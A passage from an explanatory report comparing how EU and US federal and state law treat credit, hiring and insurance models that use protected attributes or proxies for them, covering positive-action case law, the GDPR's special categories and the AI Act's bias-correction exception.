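European law allows more help for a disadvantaged group than American law does, but it probably doesn't allow group thresholds. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice let a German state prefer women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were under-represented, provided that it considered each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. The attribute-aware lender in Case 2 approves members of group b with a 70% chance of repaying and refuses members of group a with a 90% chance. Its policy looks much more like the Swedish rule than the German one.

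### Sensitive data under the AI Act

A European firm that wants to train or audit with A must also comply with data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an insurer can use customers' sex to compute averaged prices far more easily than a lender can use their ethnicity. Estimating ethnicity from names does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly.

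The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a narrow exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. Providers may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

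This permission covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it supports using A in training. It does not change what counts as discrimination, so a provider could lawfully hold ethnic data and still produce a model that discriminates. As first enacted, the permission also leaves out firms that use a system built by someone else, although they are the ones who see its results on real applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to these firms and to AI systems outside the high-risk category.

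### Requirements by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Model receives A | Model uses proxies | Trained with A, deployed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law: credit other than mortgages | Unlawful for race and sex; limited use of age allowed | Under the CFPB's rule, unlawful only if somebody intended the proxy to help or harm a group | Unsettled; riskier if the aim is to change approval rates |
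| US federal law: mortgages | Unlawful for race and sex | Unlawful if intended; courts can also hear disparate-impact claims | Unsettled; group data help to find less harmful alternatives |
| US federal law: employment | Generally unlawful; Congress expressly banned separate cut-offs on tests | Unlawful if intended; workers can still sue for disparate impact, though the EEOC rarely acts | Unsettled; *Ricci* supports fair design, while the Justice Department opposes changes meant to alter racial balance |
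| Illinois: employment | Generally unlawful | AI must not have a discriminatory effect, and zip codes must not serve as a proxy | No specific rule; the model's effects still count |
| California: employment | Generally unlawful | Closely correlated inputs count as proxies; unlawful if their use discriminates and no defence applies | No specific rule; good bias testing helps the employer's defence |
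| Colorado: insurance | Unfair discrimination by race, sex and other attributes is unlawful | The same ban covers external data and predictive models | No specific rule; the 2023 draft would have required tests with estimated race |
| European Union | Direct discrimination if it leaves someone worse off, with very few exceptions | Direct discrimination if the proxy is inseparable from A or ethnicity is the reason for using it; otherwise the firm must justify it | Possible; strict conditions for ethnicity and other special categories, fewer for sex and age |
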